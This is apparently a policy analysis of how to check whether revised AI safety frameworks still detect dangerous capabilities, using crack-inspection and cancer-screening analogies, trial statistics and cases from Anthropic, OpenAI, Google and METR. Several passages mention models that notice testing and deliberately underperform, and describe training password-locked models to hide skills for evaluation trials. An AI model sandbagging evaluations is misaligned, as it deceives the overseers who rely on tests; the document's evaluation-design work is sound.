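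*In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), a bulletin from AFLCMC, the part of the US Air Force that manages its aircraft, lists these sizes for many techniques. The table gives some of the sizes for eddy current inspection, in which a probe induces currents in the metal and a crack disturbs them. The lengths are in inches and apply to cracks at the edge of an aluminium part.

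| Probe | Found half the time | Found 90% of the time | Found 90% of the time, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil probe | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Pencil probe with an edge guide | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Bull-nose probe | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.080 |

Engineers use the last column to set inspection intervals. Inspectors using a pencil probe often find 0.1-inch cracks, but engineers plan as if the probe might miss any crack shorter than 0.25 inches. AI developers tend to report the capabilities their tests found, but a screener needs to know the most capable model the tests could have missed.

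*NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial NASA uses to qualify individual inspectors. An inspector gets 29 cracks of about the same size, mixed with uncracked specimens, and must find all 29. Someone who finds such cracks only 90% of the time would pass less than 5% of the time (0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 4.7%), so a perfect score gives 95% confidence in a detection rate of at least 90%. An inspector who missed one would need to find 45 out of 46 for the same confidence.

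No AI developer has 29 independent models that it knows have a particular dangerous capability. It could use saved checkpoints from one training run, but these are so alike that a test might catch or miss nearly all of them together. It could also train models to have a capability and hide it, as researchers have done to study sandbagging. Such models may be easier or harder to catch than models that hide a capability without being trained to.

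NASA's history shows how much artificial specimens can mislead. A 1973 study for the Space Shuttle used 420 cracks that NASA's contractors had grown in aluminium panels. After the contractors etched the panels with chemicals, many cracks were visible to the naked eye on close inspection. The study included no uncracked specimens, and its analysis grouped cracks of very different depths as if they were equally easy to find. NASA used flaw sizes based partly on this work for five decades. When Parker and colleagues reanalysed the data with modern methods, they found that the published sizes were generally too small, so inspectors could miss larger cracks than engineers had assumed. Many programmes had still used the figures successfully, so a good record is weak evidence of a test's sensitivity.

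Inspectors in a modern trial don't know which specimens have cracks, and each sees them in a different random order. The trial should also reproduce the time pressure of real inspections, because people with unlimited time may find more cracks than they would at work. An AI trial should apply the same conditions to its evaluators. But unlike a cracked specimen, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A detection curve based on models that always do their best would be of little use for a model that deliberately underperforms.

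### From crack growth to an inspection interval

The Air Force requires repeat inspections within half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest reliably detectable size to the size at which the part could break. Inspectors therefore get about two chances to find each crack. If each inspection has a 90% chance of finding the crack and the two are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time.

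Suppose a crack doubles in length every 2,000 flights and becomes critical at two inches. A pencil probe reliably detects cracks as small as 0.25 inches. A crack of that size takes three doublings, or 6,000 flights, to reach two inches. The inspection interval is half that, 3,000 flights. The bull-nose probe reliably detects cracks as small as 0.08 inches, which would allow an interval of about 4,600 flights. If cracks grew twice as fast, both intervals would halve.

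This calculation gives how much less often tests can be run as they improve, which Anthropic's argument for a longer interval did not. At ninefold yearly growth, a model takes 9.8 months to cross the company's original 6× buffer, so the Air Force rule would require an assessment every 4.9 months. At double that pace, it would require one every 2.4 months. A six-month interval would be too long in either case, even if the tests reliably detected every model above the alert.

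The rule depends on predictable growth. Engineers can measure how fast cracks lengthen under known loads, but AI capabilities are much less predictable. New training methods can bring sudden jumps, which halving the expected time does not allow for. A developer could base the interval between tests on the fastest jump it has seen, but a later jump may be faster.

Even when cracks are predictable, the method fails if people misread the evidence. On February 20, 2021, a fan blade broke off in the right engine of United Airlines flight 328 about five minutes after the Boeing 777 took off from Denver. The engine caught fire, but the aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the rules required an inspection every 6,500 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight). The blade broke 2,979 cycles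 after its last inspection.

That 2016 inspection had picked up faint signs where the crack began, but inspectors attributed them to camera noise or loose dirt. Under the criteria of the time, the blade should have had a second inspection or a team review of the images, but the NTSB found no record of either. After a similar failure on another aircraft in 2018, reviewers re-examined the images and still saw nothing unusual. The later review gave little protection because it used the same images and the reviewers made the same mistake.

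The investigators blamed both the inadequate inspection and the long interval. After another fan blade failure, Japan's transport safety board, the JTSB, also concluded that the method and the intervals had probably been insufficient. After the Denver failure, the engine's manufacturer cut the interval for the old inspection to 1,000 cycles and added an ultrasonic inspection, which can find smaller cracks, every 275 cycles. Under the new schedule, a blade like the one on flight 328 would have had two of the old inspections and ten ultrasonic ones before it broke. The manufacturer increased both frequency and sensitivity instead of choosing between them, but it learned that both were needed only after blades had broken in flight.

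### Cancers that appear between screens

Cancer screening programmes can directly count what they miss. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within a set time after the last, that the previous screen did not detect. A programme's sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan but overlooked, while others grew large enough to cause symptoms before the next scan was due.

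The balance depends on how long a tumour is detectable before it causes symptoms. Suppose that period is always two years, and a mammogram detects 70% of detectable tumours. With yearly screening, each tumour is screened twice while detectable, so the programme detects 1 − 0.3² = 91% of them if the two results are independent. With screening every three years, a third of tumours become detectable and cause symptoms between screens. The programme then detects only 0.7 × 2/3 ≈ 47%, even though each mammogram is as sensitive as before.

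The average time a tumour is detectable can hide how many tumours a screening programme misses. If every tumour is detectable for two years, a perfect test every two years finds all of them. If half are detectable for one year and half for three, the average is still two years, but the programme finds only 75%, because it misses half of the fast-growing tumours. For AI, the corresponding period runs from when tests could first detect a dangerous capability until exposure. A screener should estimate this period separately for each capability, and for sudden jumps as well as steady growth.

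Detection also has to come while there is still time to act. Van Ravesteyn, Heijnsdijk and colleagues (2011), in *Prediction of higher mortality reduction for the UK Breast Screening Frequency Trial*, gave each simulated tumour a size at which screening could find it and a size beyond which treatment could no longer cure it. In their model, finding a tumour after it passes the second size does not save the patient, just as finding a crossing after exposure does not prevent a miss.

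### Yearly or three-yearly mammograms

Between 1989 and 1996, the British trial they simulated randomly assigned 99,389 women aged 50 to 62 to have either a mammogram every year for three years or a single one after three years. The main analysis covered women whose first screen had found no cancer.

| | Yearly screening | One screen after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the main analysis | 37,530 | 38,492 |
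| Cancers found by screening | 206 | 135 |
| Cancers found in other ways | 81 | 113 |
| Share found by screening | 72% | 54% |
| Invasive tumours of 20 mm or less | 73% | 66% |
| Deaths from these cancers | 50 | 55 |

The rate of cancers found outside screening was about a quarter lower among women screened yearly, and their tumours were smaller. Over a median follow-up of thirteen and a half years, their risk of dying of breast cancer was 0.93 times that of the other group. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.37, so yearly screening might have prevented more than a third of the deaths or none.

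The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *My sister lives abroad and she gets more frequent breast screening* cites the trial's 2002 results as showing that three years is about right. The trial doesn't justify much confidence in that. Its planners had expected yearly screening to cut deaths by 25%, but van Ravesteyn and colleagues thought this too optimistic. Their simulation predicted a 17% cut, and they calculated that a trial would have to invite about 945,000 women to detect it reliably. They still thought the benefit was probably too small to justify the costs and harms of yearly screening. That is a reasonable argument for the longer interval, but it doesn't mean that the interval makes no difference.

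More recent trials of reduced effort use a better design, called *non-inferiority*. Researchers decide beforehand how much worse the method that takes less work may be, and accept it only if the results rule out anything worse than that. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports such a trial. Swedish clinics used AI to decide whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and the researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per thousand with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, so the new method passed, and it reduced the radiologists' work.

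The British trial would have failed a test like this. Inverting its figures shows that women screened every three years had 1.08 times the risk of death of those screened yearly, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.59. The trial therefore could not rule out an increase of more than half. A developer that reports "no significant difference" under its new rule may be in the same position, and a screener should ask how large a loss the evidence rules out.

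Doctors have also found a case where fewer scans seem safe. ecancer's *Some breast cancer survivors may safely de-escalate mammography three years after surgery* reported that women aged 50 or over who moved to less frequent mammograms had similar outcomes to those who continued yearly. The researchers had good reason to try this because, as *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance in people with breast cancer* explains, better treatment had halved the share of cancers that returned in or near the breast, from 30% in 1990 to 15% in 2011. Frontier AI models, by contrast, are getting closer to the thresholds, so a developer can't usually argue that the underlying risk has fallen.

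An AI developer could keep its own count of interval crossings, meaning crossings that users, outside researchers or an accident revealed after an assessment had found nothing. The count would probably be too low. A growing tumour usually causes symptoms eventually, but a dangerous capability may stay unnoticed while nobody uses it, and somebody who does use it may hide the fact. The numbers would also be tiny, because a developer releases only a handful of frontier models a year. In Sweden, comparing two rates of under two per thousand took more than 100,000 women.

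Cancer researchers partly compensate for small numbers by measuring how large tumours are when they are found. Van Ravesteyn and colleagues estimated that a trial using measures of this kind would need about 345,000 women instead of 945,000. A developer could similarly record how far past a threshold each model was when an assessment caught it. Even three or four crossings might then show whether assessments were catching models later under a new rule than under the old one, long before there were enough misses to count.

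## Evidence that a revised rule detects as well as the old one

When Anthropic made its assessments less frequent in 2024, it gave a reason in its change log but did not compare what the old and new rules would find. A developer can make that comparison by running both procedures on the same models, or by reviewing known threshold crossings and working out when each rule would have caught them. Outsiders mostly lack the information needed for either method, so their confidence in a revision depends on what the company publishes or shows to a reviewer.

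### Making models for a trial

A side-by-side trial needs models that have a dangerous capability, and developers have few of them. They can make test models by training copies of a capable model to hide a skill, as researchers have done with password-locked models. It's best to hide the skill in several ways, so that one copy might show it only after a password, and another only with software tools or after many attempts. If the new procedure has dropped tools, it will miss the skill in the copies that need them. The skill can be a harmless stand-in, such as difficult but safe laboratory chemistry, so nobody has to build a model that is good at making weapons.

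Some models in the trial should lack the skill, because otherwise assessors who reported the skill in every model would get a perfect score. As in trials of aircraft inspectors, the assessors must not know which models have the skill or how many do, and they should work under realistic time pressure.

The people applying one procedure also must not know the other procedure's results. One solution is to use two teams. The first team applies the old procedure to a random half of the models and the new procedure to the rest, and the second team does the reverse. Every model goes through both procedures, and if one team is better, both procedures benefit about equally.

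The people who normally judge the results should give a verdict on each model, because comparing only test scores would cover step (c) but not step (d). To cover step (a), the organisers can slip altered models in among ordinary updates and see which ones staff send for a full assessment. This would be the most useful part of the trial for a revision like Google's, which changed the conditions for reassessing an updated model.

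Test models made from the same base model provide less information than the same number made from different base models. Suppose a developer makes 40 test models from four base models, ten from each, and results for models with the same base have a correlation of 0.3. The trial then provides about as much information as one with 11 unrelated models (40 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 10.8). Using more base models would help more than making more copies of the same four.

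### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose the old procedure catches 18 of 20 models that have the skill and the new one catches 16 of 20. The developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference. But the new procedure did 10 points worse, and if each procedure had its own 20 models, the rough 95% range for the difference is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.22,

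or from −12 to 32 points. The new procedure might be 12 points better than the old one, or it might miss nearly a third of all crossings that the old one would have caught.

The smaller the trial, the easier it is to get this reassuring result. With five models for each procedure, the old one could catch all five and the new one only two, and the difference still wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level.

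### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

In a non-inferiority test, the design used in the Swedish mammography trial, the new rule passes only if the whole 95% range for the loss stays within a margin the organisers chose beforehand. With a margin of 10 points, the new rule fails badly in the trial of 20 models, because the range extends to 32 points. The test therefore gives a developer that wants its new rule to pass a reason to run a larger trial.

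Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm to risk, so the team that wants the revision shouldn't choose it alone. A margin of 10 points allows up to one extra miss for every ten crossings. That would be hard to defend for a biological weapons threshold, where a single miss could be catastrophic.

The margin should also apply to the total loss since a fixed early version, like the running total that nuclear plants keep. Otherwise, five revisions that each lower the detection rate by five percentage points could take it from 65% to 40% without any of them failing.

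The trial also has to be hard enough. If the hidden skills are easy to find, both procedures will catch every model, but so would a bad procedure. The organisers can check for this by adding a third, deliberately weakened procedure, for example one that allows only one attempt and no tools. If it does as well as the other two, the trial is too easy to show that the new rule is any good.

### What a paired comparison saves

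Putting every model through both procedures can make the comparison more precise, because models that both catch or both miss have no effect on the difference. Suppose that, out of *n* models, only the old procedure catches *b* of them and only the new one catches *c*. The loss is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, and its rough 95% range is that figure plus or minus

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

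The table shows two trials in which the old procedure catches 18 of 20 and the new one catches 16.

| Caught by both | Only by the old | Only by the new | By neither | Rough 95% range for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 to 23 points |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −14 to 34 points |

In the first trial the procedures mostly agree, and pairing narrows the range from 44 points to 26. In the second they often disagree, and pairing doesn't help. Neither result would pass with a margin of 10 points.

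Passing takes far more models. If the two rules are in fact equally good, a developer who wants an 80% chance of passing needs about 7.85 × *d* ÷ *m*² models, where *d* is the share of models on which the rules disagree and *m* is the margin.

| Share on which the procedures disagree | Models needed for a 10-point margin | Models needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 140 | 560 |
| 10% | 80 | 310 |
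| 6% | 50 | 190 |

The first row shows what to expect if both procedures catch 90% of the models and fail independently. Even if a developer runs both procedures on 20 models and the new one catches everything the old one does, the true share of models that only the old one would catch could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 models with the same result.

No developer will run 59 full assessments, each lasting weeks, to justify one revision. A small blind trial is still worth running because it can show that a revision is bad. For example, if the new procedure misses all four copies that need software tools and the old one catches them, the problem is clearly in how the new procedure handles tools.

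Comparing scores can show more than comparing verdicts, and with fewer models. Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of a test on ten models that aren't dangerous. The new version gives scores eight points lower on average, and the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of four points. The 95% range for the average gap is roughly 5 to 11 points, so ten models are enough to show that the new version draws out less skill. The developer can restore the effort missing from the new version or lower its alert threshold to match. This is close to the nuclear rule on changed methods, and a company could follow it by running both versions of a test on its next few releases. The comparison can't detect a loss in the trigger or in the final judgement, and it misses any skill that neither version draws out.

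### Replaying past crossings

A developer can also test the rules against its own history. For each known crossing of a capability threshold, staff keep the threshold fixed and use dated records to work out when the old and revised rules would each have required an assessment, and what that assessment would probably have concluded. A rule that gives a later date may still be acceptable if that date comes before exposure. Three well-known cases show how much of this an outsider can do.

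On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against model theft and misuse for weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 had done so. Its previous major model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on February 24. If Anthropic finished assessing that model before releasing it, the three-month limit in the 2023 policy would have required another assessment by May 24 at the latest. The six-month limit that replaced it could have allowed Anthropic to wait until late August, three months after Opus 4's release.

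Besides setting a time interval, both policies called for an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Outsiders don't know whether Opus 4 represented such an increase, but Anthropic's staff could look up the figure and finish the replay quickly. The company assessed the model before release, so the longer interval did no harm in this case.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI, too, acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Its April 2025 framework clearly required an assessment because this was a frontier release. The compute trigger in the 2023 rule might not have required one, since the tools were part of what was new, but OpenAI's promise in that rule to catch any non-trivial change should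 have covered them. In this case, the newer trigger does at least as well as the old one. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had been warning since February that its models were close to High, and its staff would probably have tested the system under any rule.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold in November 2026

The third case concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the company's stock market filing. In the first, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

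Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers a doubling of progress that the company can "observe or expect". If it had covered only what Anthropic observed in current models, the company apparently would not have declared a crossing on November 10. Replaying this case suggests that deleting "or expect" would delay detection, even if someone described the change as a clarification.

How late the actual decision came depends on when the threshold was crossed, which nobody can determine. METR thought it plausible that this had happened by July 15, the last day covered by Anthropic's August risk report. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. If the threshold was crossed on July 15, the announcement came 118 days late, and at the doubled pace effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time. If it was crossed in early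 November, there was hardly any delay. A replay should work through both dates instead of choosing one.

The case also exposes a weakness in the reporting schedule. Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, and the policy allows six months before the next, so a reader relying on regular reports might have waited until February 2027 to learn of the decision. The public learned of it sooner because the company was preparing to sell shares. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

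### Crossings missing from the record

All three cases are on record because somebody noticed them. A replay can't include crossings that nobody noticed, so it can make the revised rule look better or worse than it is.

Suppose 20 models crossed a threshold and the old rule found 13 of them, so the company's record contains only those 13. The new rule would have found ten of the 13, plus four of the seven that the old rule missed. The new rule finds more crossings in total, 14 compared with 13, but in a replay of the record it scores ten out of 13 while the old rule scores 13 out of 13. Suppose instead that the new rule finds 12 of the 13 and none of the other seven. Its detection rate is then 92% in the replay but only 60% across all 20 models.

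In the 2025 cases, Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not rule out that their models had crossed a capability threshold, so one or both models may not have crossed it. Replaying such cases shows when each rule would have raised an alarm, but not whether the model had crossed the threshold.

A developer can find some of the missing crossings by retesting its old models. If today's elicitation methods reveal a dangerous skill in a model released a year ago, the earlier assessment may have missed a crossing. Staff would have to separate skills that a determined user could have drawn out at the time from those that only newer tools can draw out. Retesting takes a lot of work for models that may no longer be in use, but it is the most direct way to find out what the old rule missed.

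The record should also include failures discovered by accident. The breach at Hugging Face belongs there because OpenAI had underestimated the model involved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Although the gap was a failure of safeguards rather than a missed threshold crossing, it shows how long a fault can last at a company that is actively looking for faults.

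Hindsight can also distort the replay, because staff who know that a model turned out to be dangerous tend to assume that any reasonable assessor would have seen the danger. The people who do the replay should come from outside the original team and see the records in chronological order, without knowing how each case ended.

### What outsiders and insiders can see

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
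|---|---|---|
| Framework and change log | Which rules changed, and the company's reason | Whether staff followed either rule |
| System cards and risk reports | Results and conclusions for named models, with some of the methods | Models that nobody assessed, and anything the company redacted |
| Internal records | Exempted versions, effort spent on each test, effective compute, dates of internal use | Crossings that nobody noticed |

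Anthropic's risk reports must cover the evaluations and results for each model in scope and discuss noteworthy changes in how the company limits risk, but they don't have to compare an old testing procedure with a new one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, welcomes them because the company revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He says this judgement assumes that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

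Fewer people inside Anthropic can now check whether a revised rule detects as well as the old one. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. Anthropic says some details are sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows. That is reasonable, but the withheld details may be the ones someone would need to judge a revision.

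Under version 3.4, an outside reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must keep confidential information to themselves, but the company can't otherwise restrict what they publish. They also have to say whether they agree with the company's stated reasons for redactions.

The November decision may not make such a review compulsory. The firm requirement applies only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. But the company based its decision on future models and its overall pace, and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model doesn't appear to have met the threshold. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic plans outside review of its reports once the threshold is met, without tying that review to a particular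 model. If the company reads its policy narrowly, the firmer rule might not apply to the more important of the two statements.

### METR's review of the August report

METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 report is the best public example of what access to a private version adds. The private version put Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two, while the public version gave only an upper limit. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold. However, Anthropic privately thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

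From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR data on training runs, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and let it interview staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given access to them. One of the most useful facts it obtained was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A screener would need that date to work out when exposure through internal use began, and companies rarely publish it.

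Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its wider study of acceleration, published the same day, METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it redacted that study to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

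The redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. Five days later, Anthropic concluded, based on its expectations for future models, that it had met the threshold. The public can therefore see the conclusion but not the forecasts behind it.

Terms of access can differ even between reviews of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because if every review is subject to one, readers can't tell how many critical reviews were never published. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

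Outside review can also improve what a company publishes. For the February 2026 risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to make the updates to its public report that the review anticipated. METR also published both versions of its review and explained how they differ.

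These reviews examined one report at a time, and none compared an old testing rule with a new one. A reviewer with this kind of access could do so if the developer supplied scores from both procedures on the same models. The reviewer would publish only the size of the gap between them. That would reveal very little about how to build a better model, so the usual argument for redaction would be weak.

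### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI makes the same commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework, and also sends material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company.

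The Act doesn't define "material" or specify what a justification must contain, so a developer doesn't have to provide any evidence about detection. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it writes "this change does not reduce our ability to detect dangerous capabilities" and knows that is false. It takes much less risk by writing that it has made its process more flexible.

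The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed, with a version number and date. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of an update within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has separate sections for what triggers a reassessment of the framework, what the reassessment covers and the changelog, so companies that copy it will have a place to record why they made changes.

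Regulators can therefore see more than the public can. California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's risk reports is broadly similar to what these summaries and the EU's model reports are supposed to contain.

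Both sets of duties apply to the framework a company uses to comply with them, which may not be the one that governs its most important tests. If OpenAI cut the testing requirements in its Preparedness Framework, it might not be legally required to justify the cut unless the Frontier Governance Framework also changed materially. The Frontier Governance Framework describes testing so generally that OpenAI could make many cuts without changing its wording.

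In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate from its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions but doesn't promise to explain them. It usually explains them anyway, but the change log entry for the complete rewrite of February 2026 has only two sentences and a link to an explanation elsewhere.

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to show that a new rule would find as many crossings as the old one. The brief explanation Anthropic gave in 2024 for its six-month interval would probably satisfy both.

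## Screening a revision step by step

A screener usually has to start from the old and new texts of a framework. The procedure below leads from those texts to a verdict and works best for one capability threshold at a time.

1. List every clause that the developer changed, moved or deleted, including softened verbs such as "will" to "aim to".
2. Assign each change to the trigger, the timing, the tests or the final judgement, or to none of them.
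3. Write down the least testing a developer could do under each text and still be following it.
4. Estimate how the change affects the chance of catching a model near the threshold.
5. Ask what evidence would settle any remaining doubt.
6. Conclude "no loss", "loss" or "cannot tell".

Anyone can do the first three with published documents. The other three go much better with access to the company's records.

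### Listing the changes

A screener can borrow the method of Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looks for the passage in the newer version that covers the same thing, then searches the newer version for commitments that the older one lacks. The order matters because a screener who reads the newer version first can easily overlook a deleted clause.

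Zhu also ranks verbs by how firmly they bind. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice ("we test") come first, then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A change to a lower-ranked verb counts as a weakening even if the rest of the sentence stays the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give an example from Google in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In version 2 of its framework, Google said it "will" update a model's safety case through simulated attacks and new threat models. In version 3, it said it "may" update the safety case if monitoring after release makes this necessary.

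The words that introduce a list can matter as much as the verb. Suppose a framework promises tests with "tools, including web search and code execution". If the developer deletes "web search", evaluators no longer have to provide it. If the list had begun with "for example" instead of "including", Zhu would treat the deletion as immaterial, because the items would only illustrate the rule.

The developer's own changelog is a poor substitute for this list. Zhu calls a change silent if someone who read only the developer's account would not learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. 64% of material changes were silent. In a little over half of those, the developer named the general subject but not how the commitment had changed. Microsoft, for instance, reported "adjusting the update cadence" when it moved its regular discussion of how to improve the framework from every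 six months to every twelve.

Longer explanations are not necessarily more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long and omitted 67% of the changes, while Google's account of its version 3.1 was 358 words long and omitted 48%. But Google's account identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments and none of the six weakened ones. Across all the developers that published an account, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were omitted. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

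Some of the unannounced changes directly affected detection. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave the new schedule for risk reports but did not mention that it had dropped the requirement to assess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Outside readers, including Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed this out. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's 2025 changelog mentioned the footnote that ordinarily exempts distilled and fine-tuned models from additional safety measures.

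A *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion, solves most of this problem. Anthropic publishes redlines for its recent versions, though not for the rewrite that produced version 3.0. Zhu traced the next revision, version 3.1, and found 15 blocks of edits in the redline, nine of which produced five material changes. The two written summaries did not adequately describe two of those five changes. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, so the screener still has to read them all.

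Redlines also don't help when a company quietly replaces a file. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed the text but kept the same web address or version number, and two of the changes were material. A screener should therefore keep dated copies instead of trusting version numbers.

The list will include many changes that don't matter. When METR revised its example framework in November 2025, it moved the section on timing to the front and left it out of the table of contents. Anyone comparing only the tables of contents would have thought the rules on when to test had been removed. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' published policies, logged a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework in September that was mainly the removal of a "Loading…" message. The service rated the change as low severity, but someone still had to check it.

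### From wording to testing

Most changes to a framework have little to do with finding dangerous capabilities. Of the 480 or so material changes in Zhu's study, about 38% concerned the scope, triggers or methods of evaluations, or the involvement of outsiders. The rest concerned matters such as security, safeguards, disclosure and governance. A screener can assign most of these to "none", but a few can affect the final judgement, such as a change in who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

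"None" doesn't mean harmless. In 2026 Meta changed its response to a model at its "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This seriously changes what the company does about a dangerous model, but it doesn't change the chance of discovering that the model is dangerous. Recording it as a loss of detection would be wrong, but the change is still important, so it makes sense for the screener to pass it to whoever reviews safeguards.

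For the remaining changes, the screener asks how little testing the company could do and still honestly claim to follow the text. The answer doesn't depend on how strong the wording sounds. A company could satisfy "We will rigorously evaluate our models as appropriate" with one attempt at each task, even though that sounds stronger than "we will run ten attempts at each task".

Comparing only the testing that each version guarantees can mislead when the old version's targets were not binding. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that Google's first framework often used the word "aim" but never "commit". Google could therefore have missed every one of its 6× and three-month testing targets without breaking a promise. Deleting the targets still matters, because a company that aims to test every three months has to explain itself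 if it runs no tests for a year, and a company without that target doesn't. A screener who compared only the guaranteed testing would miss this change, so the screener should record what the company actually did under the old text as well as what it had to do.

Unclear wording raises a similar difficulty. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google's three-month rule covered models already in use. A senior Google DeepMind employee replied in a blog comment that it did, and that the wording had been poor. Comments like this don't bind the company, and Zhu doesn't count them as part of a developer's account. In such cases, a screener should treat the narrower reading as the minimum and ask the company to put the answer in the next version of the framework.

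### Sorting common changes

The table gives a starting verdict for common changes. The screener may reach a different verdict after checking the last column.

| Change | Affects | Starting verdict | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing team gets a new name | None | No loss | Whether it kept its staff and its access to models |
| Test details move to another binding document | None | No loss | Whether the company can edit that document without telling anyone |
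| A saturated test gives way to a harder one | Tests | No loss | Scores on both tests for the same model |
| A six-monthly test becomes a test before every release | Trigger and timing | No loss if releases are frequent | Models that only staff use |
| "Will test" becomes "aims to test" | Trigger or timing | Cannot tell | How often the company has missed its aims |
| A number becomes "appropriate" | Whatever the number governed | Cannot tell | Whether an internal rule keeps the number |
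| The definition of a "new model" gets narrower | Trigger | Loss | Whether any excluded version could be near a threshold |

Moving a clause to another document is harmless only if the clause stays the same. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned audits of its security programme that it expected to include independent validation of risk assessments and testing by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 removed those plans. Zhu found their nearest counterpart in the company's separate compliance framework, which says more generally that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of that framework from the site that hosts it, so outsiders can't check its changelog against them. This change affected security rather than the detection of dangerous capabilities, but a rule on testing for those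 capabilities could lose detail in the same way.

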